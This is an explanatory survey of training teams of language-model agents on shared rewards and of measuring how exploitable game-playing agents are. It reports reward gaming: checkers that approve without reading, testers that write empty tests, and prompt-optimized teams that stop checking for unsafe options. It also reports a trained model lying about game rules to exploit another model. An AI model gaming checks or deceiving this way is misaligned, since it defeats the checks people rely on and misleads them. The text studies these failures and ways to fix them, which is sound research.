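The Among Us and bargaining experiments used game results to train what a language model says to other players, but none of these later Diplomacy projects did. Welfare Diplomacy and the 2025 test system rely on prompting, Richelieu adds a memory, and DipLLM learns only moves. This line of work therefore has not tested how such training affects alliances and betrayal in a seven-player game.

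## Training teams of agents on a shared reward

A developer who builds several agents to do a single job can give them all the same reward, so that no agent profits from betraying another, as an ally in Diplomacy might. For example, a programming team might have a planner that breaks the task into steps, a coder that writes the program, and a checker that tests it and sends back corrections. The agents take turns adding messages to a shared record, and at the end a program grades the result.

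Most teams of agents consist of ordinary models with different prompts. In joint training, the team attempts many tasks, and reinforcement learning updates the agents according to whether the team succeeds. Because the reward is shared, no agent gains by cheating a teammate, just as when payoffs are summed in a social dilemma. But the developer still has to work out whose messages helped, and the team can settle on a poor way of working together.

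### Choices in setting up the training

The developer first decides whether the agents share weights. If they do, one model plays every role with different prompts and learns from every role's messages. If they don't, each agent learns only from its own messages. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions. With Qwen3-1.7B, separate weights scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on three coding benchmarks, where one agent wrote programs and the other wrote tests. Shared weights scored higher on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, at 39.6% against 35.2%. One agent reasoned in words and the other ran code, but both had to solve the same problem, so each could learn from the other's attempts. Separate weights can lead to extreme specialization. When Zhao and colleagues swapted two trained agents' roles on a path-planning task, success fell from 96% to 6%.

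The agents can learn simultaneously or one at a time. Simultaneous training is simpler because one batch of runs can update every agent, but each agent then learns from runs with the old versions of its teammates.

Agents can be rewarded for the team's success alone or for their own work as well. Zhao and colleagues add a team reward to each agent's own reward. The team reward is the share of the official tests that the coder's program passes, and the coder's own reward is the same share. The tester's own reward is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. If these shares are 70% and 90%, the coder earns 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and the tester earns 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6.

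*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses overlapping rewards to train agents that debate a question. Each agent answers, reads the other answers and revises its own over several turns. A separate verifier model scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is correct. An agent's reward for an answer combines that answer's score with the average score of everyone's later answers. If two agents score 0.2 and 0.6 in the first turn and 0.9 and 0.7 in the second, and both turns have equal weight, they earn 0.5 and 0.7 for their first answers. A poor first answer can therefore earn credit if it leads the team to a good one, but it also earns credit for improvements it did not cause.

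In the methods described here, the developer also chooses a fixed team to train, which can produce agents that work only with familiar partners. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the smallest of three trained agents with a larger and newer model, and accuracy on a set of competition problems immediately fell by 18%. The drop almost disappeared when they first trained the new model on 500 examples of the team's work to respond much as the old one had.

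Partners can also be frozen while one agent learns, but Park and colleagues argue against this. In their simplified model, working alone earns a moderate reward $R_{\text{alone}}$ at once. Contributing a partial idea earns less, $R_{\text{idea}}$, but can lead to a full reward $R_{\text{full}}$ later if the partner contributes too. With a partner who contributes with probability $\pi$, contributing is the better choice when

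$$(R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{alone}})\,\pi \ge R_{\text{alone}} - R_{\text{idea}}$$

If the three rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, collaborating is the better choice only when $\pi$ is at least 60%, so a model trained with a frozen partner that contributes half the time learns to work alone. Park and colleagues found that the best response to a fixed partner also tended to avoid collaboration in longer games, even when the partner contributed 70% of the time. Two agents at a jointly calculated equilibrium contributed much more.

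However, this game resembles the stag hunt, and two learners who both started at 50% would also drift towards working alone. Park and colleagues calculated the equilibrium in this model and did not train a pair to reach it. Raising the full reward to 1.5 lowers the threshold to 30%, which supports their decision to add incentives for successful collaboration when they trained language models.

### Measuring one agent's contribution

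Suppose a solver answers 60% of problems correctly on its own, and a checker raises the team's success rate to 66%. If the team's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the checker adds 0.06 to the average reward. The reward's standard deviation is √(0.66 × 0.34) ≈ 0.47, about eight times the checker's contribution. Comparing 500 runs with the checker to 500 without it would estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.03, so the difference would be barely detectable. Even then, the developer would not know which of the checker's messages helped.

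When agents share a reward, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed, which is known as the credit assignment problem. For a solver and a checker, a counterfactual reward reduces the noise by grading the same solver draft with and without the checker's changes. Suppose the checker repairs a wrong answer in 8% of runs and spoils a correct one in 2%. The difference in reward is then +1 in 8% of runs, −1 in 2% and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.06, which is the checker's effect on the team's success rate. Its variance is only about 0.10, because the difference is 0 whenever the checker doesn't change the outcome. About 110 drafts, each graded twice, give a standard error of 0.03.

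Training also requires a comparison between the checker's possible messages. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, propose a method called C3 that makes this comparison by running the alternatives:

1. The team completes a run, and the program records everything the agents read and write.
2. The program returns to one agent's turn and samples several messages from that agent, all with the same earlier text.
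3. The rest of the team finishes the task from each message, usually several times. The average result is the message's value.
4. The message's credit is its value minus the average value of the alternatives.

Suppose a solver revises its draft after reading the checker's comment. The program samples four comments and has the solver revise four times for each. The revisions succeed three times with the first comment, once with the second, and never with the other two, so the comments' values are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Each comment's credit is its value minus the average value of the other three. The first comment gets 0.75 − 0.08 = 0.67, the second gets 0, and the last two get −0.33 each.

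Testing alternatives to a message takes more computation when more of the run comes after it. Suppose a planner, a coder and a checker each write one message in turn, and the checker delivers the final program. An ordinary run takes three messages. Testing four alternatives for each agent, and sampling four continuations of each alternative when other agents still have to act, takes 36 messages for the planner, 20 for the coder and 4 for the checker, or 60 in total. Reinforcement learning needs several runs per task anyway, so testing alternatives can add little computation or even reduce it. For a two-agent team, Chen and colleagues sampled two messages from the first agent and four responses to each from the second, which takes 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate runs.

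The credit is unbiased but still noisy. If the result after a given message has variance $\sigma^2$, and $B$ continuations are split evenly among $n$ alternatives, the credit has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

With four alternatives and 16 continuations, this is a third of $\sigma^2$. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but dividing a fixed budget among more agents leaves fewer continuations for each. Early messages in a long chain may also make little difference to the outcome. When Chen and colleagues ranked the first agent's messages twice, using separate halves of the continuations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain.

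Methods that need less computation are less precise. CORY, an early method from 2024 that trains two copies of a model as a cooperating pair, gives every message in a run the same credit. Another option is a critic, a network that predicts how good a message is. When Chen and colleagues trained one on the same runs, its ranking of messages correlated at 0.29 with a careful reference based on 16 new continuations, compared with 0.69 for C3. Other methods delete an agent's message to see what changes. This measures the value of having the agent at all, and it may leave the remaining agents reading text unlike anything they normally see.

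C3 needs a complete record of everything that affects the rest of the run, including memory, tool results and which agent speaks next. If an agent has sent an email or changed an outside database, restoring the text does not undo the action, so the credit C3 assigns may be wrong.

### Updating one agent at a time

Suppose two checkers can each look for wrong results or slow code. The team succeeds 50% of the time if both look for wrong results, 80% if they divide the work and 30% if both look for slow code. At first, both look for wrong results. Either checker could raise success to 80% by switching alone, but if both switch at once, success falls to 30%. If one switches first and the other then runs new tests with its changed partner, the second finds that switching would lower success from 80% to 30%, so it keeps looking for wrong results.

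With a shared reward, any change that improves one agent's reward improves the team's. If agents update one at a time and no update lowers the current team's reward, the team cannot get worse over the whole sequence. Simultaneous updates have no such guarantee, because each agent estimates the effect of its update as if the others stayed the same. The danger comes from large simultaneous updates, and small ones are often safe. For example, if each checker looks for slow code in only 10% of runs, the success rate rises to 55.2%.

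Real training relies on estimates from a limited number of runs, so Xie and colleagues also limit how far each agent can move in one update, a restriction known as a trust region. The limit $\delta_i$ applies to the average KL divergence between the agent's old and new policies. After one update for each of $n$ agents, the change in the team's expected total reward is at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( L_i - c\,\sqrt{\delta_i} - \frac{\zeta_i}{1-\gamma} \Big), \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

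Here $L_i$ is the estimated gain from agent $i$'s update, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage and $\zeta_i$ is the estimation error. The formula guarantees improvement only if the gains exceed both penalties. With $\gamma = 0.9$, advantages of at most 1 and Xie and colleagues' limit of 0.01, the first penalty is about 12.7 per agent, but an agent's estimated gain cannot exceed 10, so the formula does not guarantee improvement. Xie and colleagues describe the version they calculate during training as a diagnostic, not a literal guarantee.

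The formula is more useful for comparing training schedules. To save computation, a developer might collect runs once and use them to update every agent in turn. The third agent then learns from runs that no longer reflect how the first two behave. If each agent's change adds one unit of penalty, the total for three agents is 3 units with new runs before every update and 6 with reused runs. For eight agents, the totals are 8 and 36.

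In experiments, reusing old runs hurt larger teams. Eight agents based on Qwen3-1.7B scored 87.9% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, when Xie and colleagues collected new runs before each update, and 58.7% when they reused old ones. For three agents based on Qwen3-8B, collecting new runs used only about 11% more tokens. Removing the trust region lowered the three-agent team's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 88.1% to 68.3%.

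The main experiments in *TeamTR* compare different kinds of sequential training, so they do not show that updating agents one at a time beats updating them together. Zhao and colleagues updated their agents in parallel and still obtained large gains. The theory also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, so it does not cover teams that work in parallel.

### Gains over untrained teams and single agents

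Zhao and colleagues adapted GRPO to teams in a method called AT-GRPO. At every turn, the acting agent writes a new group of four candidate messages in response to the same prompt, and the program continues with the one that earned the highest immediate reward. AT-GRPO uses less computation than C3, which continues every alternative to the end, but it can favour a message that earns a high immediate reward over one that would help later agents more.

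*MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the credit problem by training only a central agent. Several untrained agents each write several solutions, and the central agent chooses one and explains why. The other agents read its choice and try again. A round succeeds if the group produces a correct solution and the central agent picks it. If the group produces one 80% of the time and the central agent then picks it 75% of the time, a round succeeds 60% of the time, and at least one of two independent rounds succeeds 84% of the time. But the system must also recognize the correct answer and stop, or a later round may replace it. Training uses separate signals for the central agent's choice and its explanation, so a long or polished explanation does not earn credit for a correct choice.

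The table compares accuracy, in percent, for four methods. The other team is either untrained or trained by a simpler method.

| Method | Model and test | Other team | Trained team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-GRPO | Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 28.0, untrained | 33.1 | 25.7, trained |
| MAESTRO | Llama 8B, MATH | 59.2, untrained | 62.9 | 51.3, untrained, with majority voting |
| TeamTR | Three Qwen3-8B agents, AIME 2024 | 71.1, sequential training on old runs | 88.1 | 39.1, trained with one agent's share of the budget |
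| C3 | Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 74.5, same credit for every message | 82.8 | None in the main comparison |

*Stronger-MAS* reports that MAPoRL raised the accuracy of Phi-3-mini on school mathematics problems from 65.0% for the untrained model to 81.0%. An untrained team with a tool-using agent scored 84.4% on the same problems, so the ability to run code may help more than training similar agents to debate.

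None of these main comparisons gives a trained single agent as much compute as the whole team in both training and use. Zhao and colleagues come closest. Their single agent trained with the same number of samples and the same kind of reward, but in the coding task it answered once, while the team could revise for up to four turns. Letting the single agent revise its own work did not help. In coding, the trained team scored 7.4 points more than the trained single agent, but the untrained team was already 2.3 points ahead, so about 5 points came from training the team.

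The largest gains came in a game of finding a path through a grid. With Qwen3-8B, the trained team solved 96% of the puzzles and the trained single agent solved 47%. However, the team included an agent that could run code and learned to write standard search algorithms, while the single agent in this comparison had no such tool. An ablation with Qwen3-1.7B gives better evidence for joint training. A tool-using agent trained alone solved 11% of the puzzles, two agents trained separately and then combined solved 16%, and two agents trained together solved 96%.

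The 49-point gap between the TeamTR team and its single-agent baseline also overstates the benefit of a team. A single Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, more than the three agents combined, scored 81.4% on the same test without further training. Xie and colleagues cite evidence that teams often do worse than one strong model that samples many answers and keeps the best.

C3's gain was measured over five training runs per method and was much larger than the differences between runs. But answers were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a different set of tests, C3 scored an average of 2.3 points higher than the starting model, and a method with a critic scored 1.2 points higher. Each of these results came from only one training run.

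### Idle agents, copying and easy rewards

Under a shared reward, an agent that does nothing is still rewarded when the team succeeds. Suppose the checker approves every draft without reading it. The team still succeeds 60% of the time, and the checker receives the full reward each time it does. Training makes approval more likely after successes and less likely after failures, so on average its probability hardly changes. Useful criticism has an average advantage of only 0.06 over approval, which noise can easily hide. If the program instead samples several comments on each draft, approving a wrong draft scores lower than any comment that leads to a correction.

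Agents can also converge on the same answer. Three agents that are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, are right 64.8% of the time by majority vote. If two of them copy the third, the team is right only 60% of the time. MAPoRL allows copying because it gives an agent that adopts a teammate's better answer in the last turn the same reward as one that worked the answer out. Copying a correct answer helps in that run, but a team that always copies loses the benefit of independent attempts. Agents with the same weights are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Developers can check for copying by measuring how often the agents' first answers differ and how often a correct minority persuades the others.

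Individual rewards create other risks. In the coder and tester team, the tester is rewarded when a known correct program passes its tests, so it can earn its full individual reward by writing empty tests that always pass. The Among Us crewmates who learned to send empty messages found a similar shortcut. Empty tests also let the pair agree sooner, because the conversation ends when the coder's program passes. Teams did need fewer turns as training went on, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign of closer cooperation. Easier tests would also reduce the number of turns, but coding accuracy rose too, so the pair cannot have learned only to agree. Rewarding the tester for rejecting known faulty programs would remove the incentive to write empty tests.

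### Moral hazard

Economists call it moral hazard when people put in too little effort because others cannot observe their effort and they do not bear its full consequences. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in teams in 1982. Suppose extra effort by one of two partners is worth 1 to the team and costs that partner 0.6. If the partners split the proceeds equally, that partner gets only 0.5 for the effort and so does not make it.

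Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a text game for two agents:

1. Each agent has a list of options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.
2. Each agent either answers a question of its own, worth 0.35, or pays 0.10 to look up the other agent's unsafe option.
3. An agent that looked up the option can post an anonymous warning.
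4. Each agent chooses an option. The best safe option earns the agent 0.15, and both agents earn another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

If the agents always pass on and follow warnings, and an agent without a warning always chooses wrongly, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Partner looks up | Partner answers own question |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks up** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
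| **Answers own question** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Both agents looking things up is an equilibrium, and so is neither doing so. An agent does better by looking things up only if its partner does so more than 90% of the time. If the penalty for looking things up rises from 0.10 to 0.25, each agent gets 0.40 when both do it, but could get 0.50 by leaving the work to its partner. Both looking things up is then no longer an equilibrium, even though each agent would get more that way than if neither did.

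Giving both agents the average of their two payoffs removes the incentive to leave the work to the other. At a cost of 0.25, if both agents are looking up and one stops, the shared reward falls from 0.40 to 0.125. At a cost of 0.10, the shared reward is 0.55 if both look up, 0.20 if one does and 0.35 if neither does. An agent then does better by looking up if its partner does so more than 30% of the time, compared with 90% under individual payoffs. But it is still an equilibrium for neither agent to look up, so a shared reward does not ensure that the team finds the better outcome.

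Holmström showed that no rule for dividing the proceeds generally produces the best effort when the payments have to add up to what the team produced. Rewards in training are only numbers and don't have this constraint, so a developer can give every agent the team's full score minus everyone's costs. In the example of the two partners, each would then gain 0.4 from making the effort that a half share discourages.

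Malenfant also tested how models respond to private incentives, using a scripted partner and payoffs stated in the prompt. At a cost of 0.10, looking up raises the agent's payoff only if it receives more than 45% of the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to looking up very close to the predicted share at every cost tested. Claude Fable 5 looked up in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff.

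Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own prompts, to raise the average of the two agents' payoffs. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of opportunities in which the agents looked up the hidden option fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the games used for optimization, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new prompts told the agents to avoid it and take the next best. With this shortcut, each agent can also answer its own question and earn 1.00, compared with 0.55 for looking up the hidden option and giving a warning.

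Success with the optimized prompts fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of the visible values, and to 0% when the lowest-valued option was always unsafe. The original prompts reached 89.1% and 100% in these games. The shared reward had produced a team that no longer checked anything, but this was not apparent from its success rate in the original game.

Malenfant's method, CREDIT, corrected this with a counterfactual reward. It creates several games with identical visible text but different unsafe options, and replays each one with and without the lookup. An agent gets credit for the lookup only if it beats the best alternative in every version. With prompts optimized this way, Muse Spark 1.1 always did the lookup and succeeded in every game, whichever option was unsafe. OLMo-7B, a much smaller model, often failed to pass on or follow the warnings and succeeded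 in only 42.2% of the original games, up from 2.9% with GEPA. These experiments optimized prompts, not weights, but reinforcement learning on the same shared score would also reward the shortcut more than the lookup.

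## Measuring how exploitable a trained agent is

An agent may beat every opponent in a test and still lose badly to an exploiter, an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Malenfant's optimized teams had a similar hidden weakness, since they looked perfect until the games changed. In small games, researchers can calculate exactly how much an agent would lose to the strongest possible exploiter. For agents that hold conversations, they can only estimate a lower bound on that loss.

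### An exact calculation in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and gets a jack, a queen or a king. The first player bets another chip or checks. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check too or bet, and the first player then calls or folds a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Each player can face two situations with each of three cards, so the game has 12 decision points. The calculation works as follows:

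1. Write a prompt for each decision point and sample the agent's choice many times. With 400 samples each, this takes 4,800 replies, and the standard error of each probability is at most 2.5 percentage points.
2. Calculate how much each possible opponent would win. An opponent has six choices with two options each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 strategies without randomness. At least one of them is a best response, so a program can try them all, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does.
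3. Subtract the value of the game to the opponent. The first player's value is −1/18 of a chip per hand, so the second player's is +1/18.
4. Repeat the calculation with the agent in the other seat.

Suppose the agent plays first. It always bets with a king and checks with anything else. If the opponent then bets, the agent folds a jack and calls half the time with a queen. The best response folds to every bet, and after a check it bets with a jack or a king. The six deals are equally likely:

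| Agent's card | Opponent's card | What happens | Opponent's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | +1 |
| Jack | King | Opponent bets, agent folds | +1 |
| Queen | Jack | Opponent bluffs, agent calls half the time | −0.5 |
| Queen | King | Opponent bets, agent calls half the time | +1.5 |
| King | Jack | Agent bets, opponent folds | −1 |
| King | Queen | Agent bets, opponent folds | −1 |

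The opponent wins an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, so the agent's exploitability in this seat is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9.

The opponent has to infer the agent's hidden card from how the agent plays. When the opponent holds a queen, the agent is equally likely to have been dealt a jack or a king, but this agent bets only with a king. A calculation that still weighted the two cards equally after a bet would find that calling breaks even and folding loses a chip. The opponent would then call and lose two chips every time, and its average winnings would drop from 1/6 to 0, so the agent would look unexploitable. One of the algorithms in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* weighted the hidden cards equally and never reached equilibrium.

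Sampling error has the opposite effect, because the response is chosen to exploit chance errors in the estimated probabilities as well as real weaknesses. In 100 samples from a player who chooses heads exactly half the time in matching pennies, the share of heads is typically about 4 percentage points from 50%. The best response to that sample appears to win 0.08 per game, even though the player is unexploitable. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the response using half of the samples and measure its winnings on the other half.

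A language model's choices can also depend on details that a poker program would ignore. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play variants of matching pennies, with a new conversation for every decision. With balanced payoffs, Gemma 4 reasoned before choosing and, in one of the two roles, picked the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Averaged over both orders, this looks like a 50–50 mixture, but an opponent who knows the order can predict every choice. The exploitability calculation therefore has to treat each version of the prompt separately.

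Testing each choice in a new conversation can also hide patterns between consecutive choices. In a second task, Foster told the models to choose between two letters with equal probability and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which would make them easy to predict over a series of games.

Exact calculation is still possible in somewhat larger games. Leduc poker has 936 decision points, according to *StratFormer* (2026), so 400 samples at each would take 374,400 replies. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries a small network at every decision point and works backwards through the whole game to find the best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the calculation barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit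 version has about 10¹⁶⁰.

Some published exploitability scores are the sum of the best responses' winnings in the two seats, and others are the average, so scores for the same agent can differ by a factor of two. The value of the game cancels out either way, so researchers don't need to know it.

### Why estimates are lower bounds

The calculation breaks down when the action space is open, because nobody can sample the agent's reply to every possible message. Researchers can only try some opponents. For any opponent $\pi'$,

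$$U_{\text{opp}}(\pi, \pi') \;\le\; \max_{\pi''} U_{\text{opp}}(\pi, \pi'')$$

If the value of the game is 0 and an exploiter wins an average of 0.3 per game, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.3. If the exploiter wins nothing, the agent may be robust, or the exploiter may be too weak to find its flaws.

Timbers and colleagues tested how accurate such estimates are, using simple poker strategies whose exploitability is known. Their method, approximate best response, combines a search of possible continuations with a network trained against the frozen player. They compared it with local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and judges positions by a hand-written rule. The game was two-player Texas hold'em with four allowed actions, and the figures are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets.

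| Player | Exact exploitability | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of one player's exploitability and almost none of the others'. The older method did well against the player who always calls because its rule assumes that opponents call. Comparisons of two agents' estimated exploitability are therefore reliable only if the exploiter is about equally effective against both.

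### Searching for an exploit

Training an exploiter is the most general approach. It works like training a best response in PSRO, with the frozen agent as the only opponent. Any study that trains one side against a frozen model, as Bergemann and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, therefore also tests how exploitable that model is. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the agent's weights, prompt and sampling settings.
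2. Choose a starting model for the exploiter. A copy of the agent already knows the rules and can play at the agent's level.
3. Train the exploiter on the game's rewards and save it at regular intervals.
4. Pick the best saved version on one set of games, then measure it on new ones.
5. Repeat with other random seeds and other starting models, and report the strongest exploiter.

Training an exploiter takes much more compute than calculating the best response exactly. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an exploiter and 30 microseconds to calculate the best response to a stored strategy. For chess and Go, they trained exploiters for a day, using 64 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 4 for training.

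Training an exploiter can also fail when exploits exist. In chess, the exploiter beat a version of the agent saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. The agent was still not strong, since even with search it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game against these later versions and so had no reward to learn from. They suggest first training it to predict the results of the agent's games against itself.

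Searching over sampled actions needs no training. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, call their version sampled best response. At each turn, the program samples candidate actions for one player and possible actions for the others, then picks the candidate with the best predicted result. In a conversation, the program could sample 16 messages and 8 replies from the frozen agent to each, for 128 replies per turn. This method plans only one turn ahead and relies on a network's estimate of each position. It also misses any message that the sampling model is unlikely to write, such as a strange lie that happens to work.

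Another approach is to search for exploits within an abstraction of the game, which limits play to a short list of actions or groups similar ones, as the Werewolf solver did with speeches. This search takes little compute and is sometimes exact, but it misses exploits outside the abstraction. Allowing more actions doesn't always help an approximate search. Timbers and colleagues report that in poker, local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the pot or go all in.

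The test that takes the least compute is to play the agent against a held-out population of opponents it did not meet in training. With 43 opponents and 400 games each, this takes 17,200 games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this test can reward brittle agents, because none of the opponents is designed to beat the agent. Even a strong opponent can understate how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues had a near-equilibrium player face an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The near-equilibrium player won an average of 0.72 chips per hand, while an exact best response would have won 2.39. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who chose actions at random.

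An agent's losses to a held-out opponent still give a lower bound on its exploitability. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that an equilibrium strategy from the CFR+ algorithm beat every language model tested, including GPT-4o (since superseded). GPT-4o won chips from two of the three neural poker agents it played, so testing it against only those two would have made it look much stronger.

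### What to report

An exploitability estimate depends on how hard someone looked, so a report of one should include:

- The exploiter's training steps, games and computing time, with its winnings at several points along the way. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player who loses to one clever sequence of moves has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns. The amount of training an exploiter needs distinguishes the two.
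- The exploiter's starting weights, since a model that begins with no knowledge of the game may never win enough to learn.
- What the exploiter could see. It may have only the agent's messages, or also its written reasoning, its probabilities or its weights. Approximate best response uses the agent's exact probabilities to infer hidden cards, which an outsider usually can't do.
- The result of every random seed, including failures. The strongest exploiter matters most, because one success is enough to prove a weakness.
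- Confidence intervals from new games. If 20 equally good versions of an exploiter each play 400 games, the best one will appear to win nearly 5 percentage points more often than it really does.
- Wins that came from rule or format errors, counted separately. Suppose an exploiter wins 70% of games, but in 25% of all games the agent lost because it wrote an invalid move or ran out of space. The exploiter outplayed the agent in only 45% of games. Both weaknesses matter, but the second may need only a better prompt.

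### Exploiters in Diplomacy and Go

Two Diplomacy studies from 2020 measured exploitability in the version of the game without messages. Anthony and colleagues started with a network that imitated human players and improved it by repeatedly training it towards sampled best responses. This lowered the agents' measured exploitability, but they remained "fairly exploitable". Players submit their orders simultaneously, so an opponent who can predict an agent's orders has a large advantage.

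*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that SearchBot, which calculates an approximate equilibrium for each turn, was far less exploitable than earlier agents and that an expert human could not exploit it, even in repeated play. A human expert can adapt during a series of games, but plays far fewer of them than a trained exploiter. Beating people is also weak evidence of robustness, since DORA beat top human players but lost to trained exploiters.

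Timbers and colleagues trained a Go agent with AlphaZero, which learns by self-play and searches ahead during games. Even without search, the agent won every game against two established Go programs. The exploiter learned to beat the agent whether or not the agent could search, although finding an exploit took much longer when the agent searched more.

The exploit relied on how computers score Go. The exploiter never passed until the board was almost full. When both players passed, the game ended and the program counted every stone still on the board. Human players would first have removed the dead stones, those that can't escape capture, and the AlphaZero agent would have won. The agent's network predicted a win until the very end. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it saw similar positions only early in self-play and later forgot that they led to losses. The agent did make an error under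 the rules it trained on, but this is weak evidence of how well it plays by human rules.

Exploiters have also beaten more recent agents in other games. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters trained with PPO eventually won more than half of their matches in the fighting game Street Fighter against the best agents from every method tested.

### Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a small network called Solly to play Liar's Poker by self-play, using the algorithm behind DeepNash. In the main version of the game, each player holds three hidden digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears in all the hands together, and the next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If all the other players challenge, the bidder wins one unit from each of them when the bid is correct and otherwise pays one to each.

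The table shows Solly's results in the two-player game. Winnings are in dollars per 100 hands, with standard errors.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +19 ± 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +9 ± 3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

Solly beat both language models and played about as well as people who had bet thousands of dollars on the game, yet a simple exploiter beat it. The human games could not have reliably revealed this weakness, because over only 100 hands the error is almost as large as the exploiter's profit.

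Dewey and colleagues trained the exploiters with Q-learning for a million steps, using a network with three layers of 64 units. In the three-player game, they trained a separate exploiter for each seat, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two. Exploiters won about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly saved early in training but only about 0.25 against later versions. An exploiter that always won with a correct bid would earn 2 per round. Results varied little by seat. A network with layers four times as large did no better, so the exploiter's size was probably not the limit, though an exploiter trained with a different method might still win more.

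### A small model against GPT-OSS-120B

Piche and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in the game Trust-and-Split, where the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at low reasoning effort and used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to earn as much as possible against it. The small model did badly at first but began to exploit the larger one after about 50 training steps, or roughly 3,200 games, and the gap then widened. Results are averaged over three seeds, each of which took about 56 hours on one H100 GPU.

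As part of the exploit, the small model sometimes lied about the rules when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock. It claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. In an example transcript, GPT-OSS-120B spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider that its opponent might be lying. The reward curves combine the gains from this lie with the gains from simply asking for too many coins. Retesting the same exploiter with the ranking of hands stated in every round would show how much depended on the lie.

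The same training worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, though it took about 150 steps. That experiment used only one seed and cost about $300 in API fees.

By contrast, the exploiters learned to cooperate against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. Piche and colleagues ran this test with eight seeds, and each run took about 12 GPU hours. This figure is hard to compare with the 56 hours for GPT-OSS-120B because the larger model takes longer to reply.

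The result rules out a large, easily learned exploit but not a small one. Every game lasted ten rounds, so an exploiter could cooperate for nine and then ask for all the coins in the last, when the agent can no longer retaliate. This would earn it 5 extra points when it has the losing hand, which happens half the time. The average gain is therefore only 0.25 points per round, too little to stand out in a reward curve.

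### Games that are not zero-sum

Exploitability is harder to define in games that are not zero-sum, because their equilibria can have different payoffs. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 4 points each and two hare hunters earn 3 each, and it is unclear which payoff to subtract when computing exploitability. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games. One can instead measure how much more a best response earns against the agent than a copy of the agent does, but this can reward bad play.

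Consider the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows average points per round for three frozen agents.

| Frozen agent | Agent with its own copy | Best response earns | Best response's gain | Agent against the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Always cooperates | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

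The constant defector has the best exploitability score and the worst result with its own copy. Tit-for-tat has a small positive score because the best response defects in the last round, but even against that best response it earns almost three times as much as the defector. A low score alone can therefore reflect either robust cooperation or a player who never cooperates. Reporting all the columns of the table distinguishes the two cases.

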